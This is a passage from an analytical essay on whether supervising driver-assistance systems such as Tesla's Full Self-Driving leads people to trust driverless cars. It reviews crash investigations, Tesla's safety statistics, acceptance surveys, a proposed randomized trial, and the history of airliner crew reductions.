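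The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency. Uber filmed its operators, but managers seldom reviewed the video. The previous autumn, it had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Uber's conduct is closer than the operator's to the on-ramp story, in which supervising automation leads people to accept full autonomy.

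Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel's criticism of "complacency" also applies to "overreliance", since an investigator can always infer it from a driver's failure to react. The NTSB has better evidence, because it recorded what drivers were doing with their hands and phones before impact and, in Tempe, where the driver was looking. That evidence still shows reliance rather than trust. Investigators can establish that Huang left the steering to the car, but not whether he thought the car was safe or was just bored. And because they study only crashes, they can't say how many drivers do the same every day without crashing.

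### An expert's account of his own crash

Raffi Krikorian, who ran Uber's self-driving division for two years before the Tempe crash, wrote about his own crash in *The Atlantic* in 2026. His team at Uber had trained safety drivers to know when to step in. He first used Tesla's Full Self-Driving only on highways, then tried it on a local road, and "it worked well enough to become a habit" (quoted in DSHR's Blog, *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, 2026).

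About three years after he started using a supervised system, a driver was on a Sunday drive he had done hundreds of times. As the car entered a turn on a residential street, the steering wheel jerked and the car slowed unexpectedly. His hands were on the wheel, and he turned it to take over, but the car hit a wall. He had a concussion. His children, who were in the back, were unhurt.

Krikorian argues that the dangerous machine is one that works almost perfectly, because one that often fails keeps its supervisor alert and a perfect one needs no supervisor. He had good reason to trust the system on highways, but he seems to have extended that trust to local streets after only a few good drives. Three years of driving 10,000 miles a year without a failure would rule out only failure rates above one in 10,000 miles, and he presumably drove far less than that on those streets.

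But he was doing what Tesla asks its drivers to do. Electrek's summary of his essay says that people need five to eight seconds to re-engage fully after automation hands back control. If his car gave him one or two seconds, even perfectly calibrated trust might not have prevented the crash. His account is also uncertain, because he writes that his memory is hazy, that some of the account comes from his son, and that he doesn't know what the system was doing. His account is better evidence that expertise doesn't protect people than that trust caused the crash.

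### Federal investigations and sleeping drivers

American regulators have come close to endorsing the second premise for Autopilot. NHTSA began investigating Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles in 2021. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen their attention reminders. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it found that the systems did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, The Verge Today's *Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes* reports. The agency counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

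It inferred those expectations from how drivers behaved and from Tesla's design and marketing, and didn't measure them directly. Its finding is therefore better evidence that trust was too high than that supervised use had raised it.

Two later investigations concern Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 NHTSA opened one after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with the system on, by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road, according to PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes involving its so-called full self-driving* (2025). In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, it escalated another investigation, which covers about 3.2 million cars. That one examines whether the system detects when glare or dust blinds its cameras and warns the driver. Newsday reports that Tesla told regulators newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

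Both investigations are mainly about how the car behaves, but the one on visibility is also relevant to how well drivers calibrate their trust. Drivers can match their trust to the conditions only if they know when the car can't see. If the car doesn't alert them, careful drivers will expect the same performance from it as careless ones.

Complaints about sleeping drivers have also grown. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the Transportation Secretary after NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera or a driver wears sunglasses or a hat to defeat it. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* says he wanted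 answers by 30 September.

A month after his letter, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active.

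Videos show that some drivers sleep, but they don't show how many. Nordhoff's survey, in which 1% admitted to sleeping, is a better basis for an estimate. DSHR's Blog puts the number of Full Self-Driving customers at 1.1 million, and 1% of them would be 11,000 people. The survey covered other cars and older systems, so the true figure could easily be much lower or higher, but it is probably more than the 43 drivers who were filmed.

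Sleeping is also the clearest sign of unwarranted trust, because nobody who expected to have to take over would do it on purpose. But some of these people presumably fell asleep by accident after a long shift, as drivers of ordinary cars also do.

### Tesla's safety figures

A whole fleet's miles might show that a car is safe, even if one driver's miles can't. Tesla publishes its fleet's record with its supervised system and updates it every quarter. Tesla Mag gives the figures from October 2026, which cover twelve months in North America.

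| Who was driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without them | 845,915 |
| American average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

From this, Tesla claims one-ninth as many major collisions per mile as the American average. The sample is large enough, with 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles, that chance could move the rate by only about 5% either way. Some of the counting rules are also strict. Tesla includes crashes that were somebody else's fault, and attributes a crash to the system if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over.

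In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, called an earlier edition of the report, from November 2025, "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". He objects to Tesla's comparison because its American average describes cars more than 12 years old. New cars protect people better and have features such as automatic braking, whether or not FSD is in use.

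In Tesla's own table, a Tesla driven by hand with its safety features on already goes about three times as far between major collisions as the average car. So only the remaining factor of three could come from Full Self-Driving, and the rest comes from the car, its owner, and the roads where they drive.

Even the factor of three doesn't compare like with like, because drivers choose when to use the system. Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees turned it off in bad weather and at awkward junctions, which moves the hardest miles into the column for driving by hand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system makes no difference at all. Everyone crashes once per 6 million miles in easy conditions and once per million in hard ones, and the only difference is where people switch the system on:

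| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 95% | 5% | 4.8 million |
| Driving by hand | 60% | 40% | 2.0 million |

The system would appear to cut crashes by a factor of 2.4 without preventing any. The real effect of drivers' choices could be larger or smaller, and only Tesla has the data to calculate it.

Tesla has answered some of these criticisms. It acknowledges that its American average depends on assumptions about unreported crashes and the mix of cars on the road, which it says could push the figure up or down. For European regulators, it made the fairer comparison with its own cars. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports a claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes than in Teslas driven by hand with safety features on, over 63 million miles in five countries. This removes the old cars from the comparison but doesn't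 account for drivers choosing when to turn the system on.

The test record in the same European filing is weaker than it sounds. Tesla's *Article 39* reports more than 793,000 miles of test driving in eight countries with no collisions "due to" the system's performance. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about one such collision per 264,000 miles, so it is compatible with major collisions more than twice as frequent as Tesla's American average. The test cars also had drivers who were there to prevent collisions.

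That last problem affects all of Tesla's figures, which describe a car and a supervisor working together. The figures might justify switching on Full Self-Driving and watching the road, but they can't justify watching it less, no matter how many miles they cover, because they depend on somebody having watched it.

Tesla's safety statistics may well mislead drivers. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA, prompted by a Reuters investigation, that called the statistics misleading and incomplete and warned that such claims may affect how people use the system. The AAA Foundation experiment makes this concern reasonable, because it showed that a brochure admitting a system's limits can still leave drivers believing it has none. A headline about nine times fewer collisions could mislead them at least as much.

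### Crash counts without miles

Tesla's critics also use misleading numbers. UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* cites Electrek's count of 4,669 federal reports of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance since 2019, 69 of them fatal. Tesla reported 264 crashes in September 2026, the highest monthly figure so far.

A record month for crash reports is to be expected as a fleet grows. Tesla's 9.48 billion miles in a year average 790 million a month, so 264 crashes would be one per 3 million miles if they had all happened on Full Self-Driving. But some may have happened on Autopilot, whose miles Tesla's total excludes. Some reports also arrive late, such as the one for the Florida crash, which happened in May but appeared among September's filings.

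The count of 69 fatal crashes can look low when compared with the rate for American traffic, which is about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the 16.7 billion miles that Teslas have driven on Full Self-Driving since its launch would have produced about 200 fatal crashes. This comparison is as bad as Tesla's, for the same reasons, but it shows that the count alone can establish little.

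The reports also don't show whether the person or the system was driving at impact. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* describes a Tesla that crossed a median in New Jersey in August 2026 and killed another driver. Tesla confirmed that a system had been active, but the driver may have taken over before the car left the road. Campbell's (2026) *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports another case, in which the driver had taken over.

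Tesla marks the software version and the description of the crash as confidential, as it did after a passenger died in Naples, Florida, that September, according to UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*. Without the version, nobody outside the company can tell whether cars running newer software crash less.

Total miles wouldn't be enough to judge safety either, because the mix of roads changes. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) calculates that airbag crashes off the highway rose 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026, while those on highways rose 160%, to 536. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles, but also reports that driving off the highway grew from 36% to 42% of Full Self-Driving miles, and city streets have more crashes per mile. The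 overall crash rate could therefore get worse even if the system improved on every type of road.

Data on how often per mile drivers have to step in to prevent a crash, broken down by road type and software version, would settle most of this. Unlike a collision rate, it would show owners how much the car still depends on them. Tesla's safety report gives only collisions, but the company probably has much of the data it would need to estimate the intervention rate, since Krikorian notes that his car constantly logged his hands, eyes and reaction times.

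## Whether using driver assistance makes people accept driverless cars

The third premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that trust in a supervised car carries over to a driverless one. Even an owner who knows exactly how often she has to take over from her supervised car must still decide whether to ride in a car with nobody at the wheel. Researchers have studied this premise less than the first two. Most ask people about the car they have just driven, which doesn't show what those people think of a car that needs no driver.

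Trust in driver assistance may not carry over to driverless cars. In Muir and Moray's laboratory plant, distrust of the automatic pump did not spread to a separate automatic component. A driverless taxi is also a separate machine from a person's own car, and often a different company makes it.

### What users of driver assistance say about driverless cars

In 2017 the consulting firm AlixPartners asked people about features such as automatic braking, lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *People are still wary of self-driving cars* reports that 18% had used them. Of these users, 49% were confident or very confident in driverless cars, compared with 28% of non-users. Mark Wakefield, a managing director at the firm, concluded that experience makes people more confident. He said people become very comfortable, maybe too comfortable,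 once the car makes a few turns on its own.

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, found a similar gap. Among people whose cars had at least two such features, 62% viewed autonomous cars favourably, compared with 43% of those who hadn't tried them. The Drive's *Autonomous Driving* cited this as a reason to try the features before dismissing driverless cars. Its writer had enjoyed using adaptive cruise control on a five-hour drive but still wasn't ready to let a car drive itself.

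AAA, the American motoring club, reported in 2016 that drivers whose cars had assistance features were 75% more likely to trust the technology than drivers without them. According to Automotive Fleet, AAA suggested that gradual experience could ease people's fear of self-driving cars. But Digital Trends' *Education and experience keys to consumer acceptance of self-driving vehicles* makes clear that the 75% refers to trust in the features themselves, so it does not show that these drivers were less afraid of driverless cars.

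The AlixPartners and Alliance surveys also counted automatic emergency braking as experience, so some of the "experienced" people may never have used a car that steered itself. Drivers don't supervise automatic braking, which acts only when a crash is close.

More recent publications repeat the conclusion without the comparison. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) calls lower-level automation "a critical pathway" to accepting automated vehicles, but gives no separate figures for people who use it. In an earlier report in the same series, *Riding into the Future*, Boor, Rizk and colleagues (2024) write that using driver assistance makes people more comfortable with automation, though not better at understanding it. They are commenting on a question about definitions, in which 57% of people failed to say correctly what a fully self-driving car does.

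Tyron Louw and colleagues came closer to testing the premise in a large online survey in 2021. People who had used features such as lane keeping were generally more inclined to use level 3 functions, with some differences between countries, according to the summary in *Does users’ experience and evaluation of level 3 automated driving functions predict* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2023). The gap is much larger between people who have ridden in a driverless car and those who haven't. Pew Research Center (*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026) found that 40% of those who had ridden in one would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. However, they had been passengers and had not supervised the car.

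### How the gap could appear with no effect of use

All these surveys compare people who have the features with people who don't, so the gap may exist only because people who already liked the idea of driverless cars were more likely to get the features.

The AlixPartners figures show how strong that tendency would have to be. Out of 1,000 people with the same answers:

| | Had used the features | Had not | Total |
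|---|---|---|---|
| Confident in driverless cars | 88 | 230 | 318 |
| Neutral or not confident | 92 | 590 | 682 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Wakefield read the table by column. Of the 180 people who had used the features, 88 were confident, which is 49%. But it can also be read by row. Of the 318 confident people, 88 had used the features:

P(used | confident) = P(confident | used) × P(used) / P(confident) = 0.49 × 0.18 / 0.318 ≈ 0.28

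The same calculation for the other 682 people gives 13%. So if confident people were about twice as likely as everyone else to acquire the features, the whole gap would appear even if using the features had no effect.

At the other extreme, if chance alone decided who got the features, about 50 of the 180 users (28%) would have been confident anyway, and using the features would have won over the other 38. The survey is compatible with any number of conversions from 0 to 38. If confident people were more than twice as likely as others to get the features, it is even compatible with use putting people off.

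A factor of two is plausible. In AAA's survey, drivers who didn't want driver assistance features most often said they trusted their own driving more than the technology. Others thought it was too new and unproven. Someone who turns down lane keeping for those reasons probably wouldn't want a driverless car. Among drivers who did want the features, 30% said they wanted the latest technology.

People can also be enthusiastic about automated cars without having used one. Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2022), in *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*, surveyed 18,631 people in 17 countries before anyone could buy a level 3 car. About 42% intended to use one. These enthusiasts tended to be younger, male and better informed about automated cars than the sceptics. If the same kinds of people buy cars with driver assistance, owners will be more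 accepting than non-owners even before they use it.

Raue, a psychologist at MIT's AgeLab, and her colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from differences like these. *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars* (Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues, 2019) reports their analysis of a 2016 online survey of 1,484 American drivers. Respondents rated their experience with 12 technologies, from ordinary cruise control to Autopilot, and how far they would trust a self-driving car to work reliably, including in bad weather and on old streets.

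Experience and trust had a correlation of 0.43. But people with more experience also said they knew more about self-driving cars and had been driving for fewer years, and both went with higher trust. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, along with gender, education and how people felt while driving, the link fell to 0.24. This means that drivers with one standard deviation more experience had about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust than otherwise similar drivers.

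The true effect of use could be smaller than that, because the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured, and they hadn't measured, for example, a general liking for gadgets. It could also be larger, because some people may have learned about self-driving cars by using driver assistance, and adjusting for knowledge would then remove part of a real effect.

Some people in the survey may also simply have given high answers whatever the question. Respondents who reported more experience with the technologies also reported both more enjoyment and more negative feelings, such as fear and irritation, when driving, and automatic braking seems unlikely to cause both.

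### What changes after a first drive

Studies that follow the same people before and after they use a system avoid some of these problems. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a Mercedes EQS on a German motorway. The car's level 3 system, Drive Pilot, worked only in traffic and at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

None of the participants had driven a level 3 car before. They watched a two-minute video, then filled in the same questionnaire before and after driving. They had Drive Pilot on for about 15 minutes in total, on average.

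| Rating out of 7 | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.84 | 6.12 | Yes |
| Intention to use | 5.60 | 6.03 | Barely |
| Perceived safety | 4.43 | 4.70 | No |
| Importance of the driver's eyes for controlling the car | 6.23 | 5.23 | Yes |

Trust rose a lot considering that participants used Drive Pilot for only a quarter of an hour. Intention to use rose much less. The paper reports that increase as 1.15 standard deviations, but its own formula gives about 0.5. The participants were mostly already comfortable with technology. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Drive Pilot from the effect of a pleasant drive in an expensive car.

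The questions were about driving a car with Drive Pilot, so the study measured views of the system participants had used. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues still conclude that carmakers should start with a limited system and gradually widen the conditions in which it works, because early contact raises acceptance. To support this conclusion, they would have needed to also ask participants about a system that works in more conditions.

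The researchers did see one kind of carry-over, from the more automated system to the less automated one. After using Drive Pilot, some participants let go of the wheel in the same car's level 2 mode until the car warned them to take hold again. They couldn't tell whether these drivers overrated the level 2 system or confused the two modes.

Lee and colleagues studied far more people, in trials of prototype level 3 cars across Europe. They had 294 people try a motorway system and 144 try an urban one, then asked how willing they would be to use the same system again. Because the cars were prototypes, most of the motorway participants had to watch the road throughout, so in practice they were supervising the system.

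People who felt at ease in the car and found the system useful were more willing to use it again. Neither familiarity with the system nor being a professional safety driver made a difference. This is mild evidence against the idea that people come to accept automation just by spending time with it. But the researchers asked about willingness only after the drive, so they couldn't measure whether anyone had changed their mind. They also didn't ask about driverless cars.

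Lee and colleagues also describe two smaller before-and-after studies. In 2021 Feys and colleagues found that people's attitudes to automation improved after they tried a level 2 system on a public road. In 2018 Xu and colleagues found that passengers in a level 3 car rated it as more useful and trustworthy after the ride. As Lee and colleagues describe them, both studies compared people's expectations of a system with their views after trying it. Someone who expected a frightening ride and had a dull one would give higher ratings, but she may only be correcting her first guess.

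### When using a system teaches people its limits

Supervised use could also make people less willing to ride in a driverless car. A driver whose car brakes hard for a shadow or heads for the wrong lane at a junction learns what the automation can't do, and may decide that she wants to be able to take over.

In an IIHS study, *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), volunteers drove five cars with automated steering and speed control. In four of the five, drivers trusted the speed control significantly more than the steering. Most of the moments they noted as uncomfortable involved the steering poorly handling ordinary road features that a driverless car would also have to handle, such as hills and intersections.

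This study also measured only people's views of the systems they drove, as did the work by Walker and colleagues, who found that trust fell after a drive. It shows that short use can teach people a system's weaknesses, but not whether they then think less of driverless cars. They may reasonably conclude that their own car is poor, or that lane centring is a different technology from the one in a robotaxi.

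People who supervise automation for a living may view it less favorably than ordinary drivers do. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 questionnaire in which safety drivers rated automated driving functions less positively than ordinary drivers did. This could be because the safety drivers had seen the automation fail, or because the drive was part of their job.

Alerts were the most common problem owners had with driver assistance, according to J.D. Power's *Vehicle Alerts Cause Most Complaints About Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2024), and complaints about them had grown for five years. This annoyance could push people towards driverless cars. A driver who is sick of being told to look at the road might want a car that doesn't need her to, even if she trusts automation no more than before. In the German trial, four people said that using Drive Pilot was as tiring as driving because they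 felt they had to keep an eye on it. Several complained that it did too little, because its speed limit was too low for regular use.

### Public fear while supervised systems spread

In AAA's surveys of American drivers, fear of self-driving cars has risen and fallen over the years. If supervised use made people accept driverless cars, fear should fall as more people drive cars with driver assistance. In 2016, three in four drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. By January 2018, 20 million more drivers were willing to trust one than a year earlier, as Korosec (2018) reports in *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don’t Trust Self-Driving Cars*. But fear later rose from 55% to 68% in a single year, according to CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*. It was 66% in 2024, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports 61% for January 2025. The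 share who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in that last year, according to Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

The series gives little support to the hypothesis, but it isn't a good test either. If using driver assistance caused the whole 21-percentage-point gap in the AlixPartners survey, an increase in the share of people with experience from 18% to 50% would raise confidence in driverless cars across the population by 0.32 × 21, or about 7 points. AAA's figure for fear changed by 13 points in one year, so bad news about crashes could easily hide an effect of use as large as Wakefield believed in.

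*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) is more informative because it covers each level of automation separately. It draws on a nationally representative survey of about 2,000 drivers a year. Respondents watched a video explaining the levels, then said how far they would trust each one to make a crash less likely.

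Trust in level 2 rose between 2019 and 2025, and drivers worried less over time about every listed drawback of it, including over-reliance and distraction. But trust in levels 4 and 5 fell, and drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated private cars, taxis and buses, though more comfortable with automated trains. If trust in supervised cars usually spread to driverless ones, trust in both should have moved in the same direction.

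By chance, 316 drivers answered twice, once in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025, when asked which level of automation they would be most comfortable owning. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the foundation published.

| First choice | Drivers | Later chose a lower level | Same level | Later chose a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 33 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| Level 1 | 30 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
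| Level 2 | 76 | 15 | 40 | 21 |
| Level 3 | 70 | 29 | 25 | 16 |
| Level 4 | 58 | 33 | 19 | 6 |
| Level 5 | 49 | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| All | 316 | 111 | 131 | 74 |

Some of these moves don't reflect a real change of opinion. People who first chose level 5 could only stay there or move down, and people who answer carelessly tend to move towards the middle. But careless answers would produce about as many moves up as down, and 111 drivers moved down while 74 moved up.

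If supervising automation leads people to accept full autonomy, drivers who first chose level 2 should tend to move to higher levels. Most of them did not change their choice, while 21 moved up and 15 moved down, a difference that could easily be chance. S&P Global (2025) also found a preference for level 2 over higher levels in a survey of nearly 8,000 people in eight countries, although it reported that trust in autonomous vehicles was slowly rising. Many people may want partial automation for itself, not as a step towards full autonomy.

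The AAA Foundation didn't report which of these drivers had used partial automation, so it's possible that using it makes some people more accepting while news coverage makes everyone more afraid. The foundation suspects that news coverage is behind the fear, and mentions reports of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses. After earlier crashes, Cox Automotive, a market research and car services company, found that 49% of consumers would never buy a level 5 car, up from 30% in 2016. F&I and Showroom attributed the increase to high-profile accidents.

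Another problem with surveys about "self-driving" cars is that many people don't know what the term means. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, AAA found that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without supervision. In Boor and colleagues' survey, 16% thought fully self-driving cars were already available to buy or lease. Someone who thinks Autopilot is self-driving may be rating Autopilot when she says how much she trusts self-driving cars. That could produce a link between using supervised automation and accepting "driverless" cars even if her views of real ones never changed.

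People have become better at identifying full automation, but not much more confident in it. JD Power reports that 58% of consumers correctly identified full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. Its index of confidence in such cars was 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Enterprise Mobility (2025), a car rental company, found that Americans' awareness of autonomous vehicles rose by 8 points in a year while their comfort with them fell by 5.

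Americans may be warming to driverless cars. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 55% of people in Cox Automotive's 2026 study were open to using a robotaxi. But 18% of that sample said they had already used one, compared with the 5% who told Pew they had ridden in a driverless car, so Cox's respondents were probably more adventurous than most Americans.

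### An experiment that would settle it

Singer and Jenness randomly assigned drivers to different descriptions of the same car. To test the third premise, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to use the system and others not to, for much longer than one drive.

Researchers could recruit drivers who have never had partial automation and live in a city with driverless taxis. One group would get a car with partial automation for a year, and a second group would get the same model with the feature disabled. Both groups would hear the same news about robotaxi crashes, so any difference in their acceptance of driverless cars at the end would have to come from the system or from chance.

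A study could add a third group to test whether seeing a system's limits makes people more cautious. These drivers would have partial automation and get a monthly report, with video clips, of the times they had to step in. If users without reports became more willing to ride in a driverless car and those with reports didn't, that would suggest that the increase came partly from users overlooking or forgetting failures.

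Researchers should ask all participants about driverless cars before the first drive and several times afterwards, separately from questions about their own cars. It would be even better to give participants a real choice between a free trip in a driverless taxi and one in an ordinary taxi, adding cash to the driverless option until they accept it. It would also help to offer driverless taxis from two companies, including the one that made the participant's car, because trust may extend only to vehicles of the same brand.

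The number of drivers needed depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to find. Suppose that 28% of the group without partial automation would accept a driverless ride, the AlixPartners figure for people without experience. For an 80% chance of detecting a higher rate p in the other group, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [0.28 × 0.72 + p(1 − p)] / (p − 0.28)²

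| Acceptance among drivers with partial automation | Drivers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 49% | 80 |
| 38% | 340 |
| 33% | 1,330 |

Eighty drivers per group would be enough only if using driver assistance caused the whole AlixPartners gap. The trials that lent people the Volvo and the Tesla were far too small to detect even an effect that large. A trial would need somewhat fewer drivers if researchers also asked them about driverless cars at the start, because the researchers could then compare changes in answers instead of final answers.

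Lending thousands of cars for a year would be expensive. Carmakers that sell partial automation as a software option could run a cheaper trial among owners who haven't bought it, offering free access to a random selection and surveying them all. Researchers would have to keep people who decline the offer or stop using the system in the group that received the offer. Otherwise the trial would compare enthusiasts with everyone else, as the surveys did.

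The closest existing study is probably the Utah research on new users of partial automation. According to a summary of *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, the researchers periodically surveyed people's trust, perceptions and intentions. The same design would test the third premise if it added questions about driverless taxis and a randomly chosen group without the automation.

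## Why airliners still carry two pilots

If years of supervising automation lead people to accept full autonomy, airlines should have been the first to remove their pilots. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past judges in Paris with his hands in the air while a gyroscopic stabiliser kept his aeroplane level. In 1965 a British European Airways Trident became the first airliner to land automatically with passengers on board, at Heathrow. The Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982, had a flight management computer that could guide it along a whole route. On a flight pictured in the British flying magazine FLYER, an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots' hands hovered over the controls.

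American and European law still requires two pilots on large airliners, but crews used to be larger. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a cockpit in the 1950s held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. The flight engineer's job was the last of the three extra positions to be cut, and its removal is the best-documented case of a cockpit crew shrinking as automation improved.

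### The third seat

The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the job to the 1930s, when Pan American carried mechanics to make repairs at remote airfields. In 1948 American regulators required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced that limit with a test of crew workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots the same year and the Boeing 737 two years later.

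The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted a third crew member on the 737 anyway. United received its first 737 in 1968 but had to fly the type with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Federal arbitrators gave United's pilots the third crew member in 1970, but let Aloha Airlines fly with two in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two, and the pilots gave in two years later.

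The dispute reached a crisis after the FAA approved a two-pilot crew for the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after a deal averted a pilots' walkout. Its three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets.

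ALPA argued that a third person eased the pilots' workload at the busiest times, helped spot other aircraft, and could assist if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had already taken over most of the engineer's work, and that a third person with little to do might get bored and distract the others.

The task force compared accident rates for American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It counted 230 accidents, and in 74 of them investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

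| Accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The gap in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which have nothing to do with crew size. The task force put more weight on rates per departure than on rates per hour, because most accidents happen near airports. It found the safety records statistically indistinguishable and judged two-person crews "at least as safe".

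That last step went further than the data supported. The rates imply that about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews and 51 involved three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. Per hour, two-person crews had about 65% more crew-related accidents, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

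Data on near-collisions also conflicted. When three-person crews noticed a near-collision in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, which supports the union's argument for an extra pair of eyes. But two-person crews reported fewer near-collisions, 15 per million departures compared with 25 for three-person crews. The reports were voluntary, so neither figure is reliable.

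Still, the task force could draw on more than 19 million departures that two-person crews had made in over 14 years, and the 737 had flown with two- and three-person crews with no significant difference in accidents. The first 767s were meant to have a third cockpit seat, but Boeing's new jets went into service with two pilots, and every large airliner in production today has a two-pilot cockpit. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airliner had a crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, collision warnings and training also contributed to that record, so we can't tell from it how removing the flight engineer affected safety, but it makes a large harm unlikely.

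The task force also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think they were. This bears directly on the on-ramp hypothesis, because years of working with automation had not persuaded the first group that the third person was unnecessary. At least some of the pilots who accepted two-person crews probably did so after they began flying in them.

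This fits the union's later position. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* describes the two-person crew, which the union once resisted, as rigorously tested and proven to be safe. It also says Boeing required three people on the first 737s, but according to the task force's chronology, the FAA approved the aircraft for two.

### One pilot awake

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone for part of the flight. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights that now carry one or two extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting could then fly with only two pilots. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

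Forbes BiH reports that Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to look into reduced crews. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long flight by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to introduce the practice.

EASA commissioned *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) from the Dutch and German aerospace research centres. The report describes how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from a change of altitude to an engine failure, and examines what would happen in each if one pilot were asleep. It draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment tested crews in an Airbus A320 simulator for fatigue, boredom and grogginess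 after waking. In the other, crews in an A350 simulator dealt with failures and emergencies.

The proposal would extend an existing practice. European guidance already allows pilots to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. In the experimental procedure, the resting pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

### Fatigue, incapacitation and cross-checking

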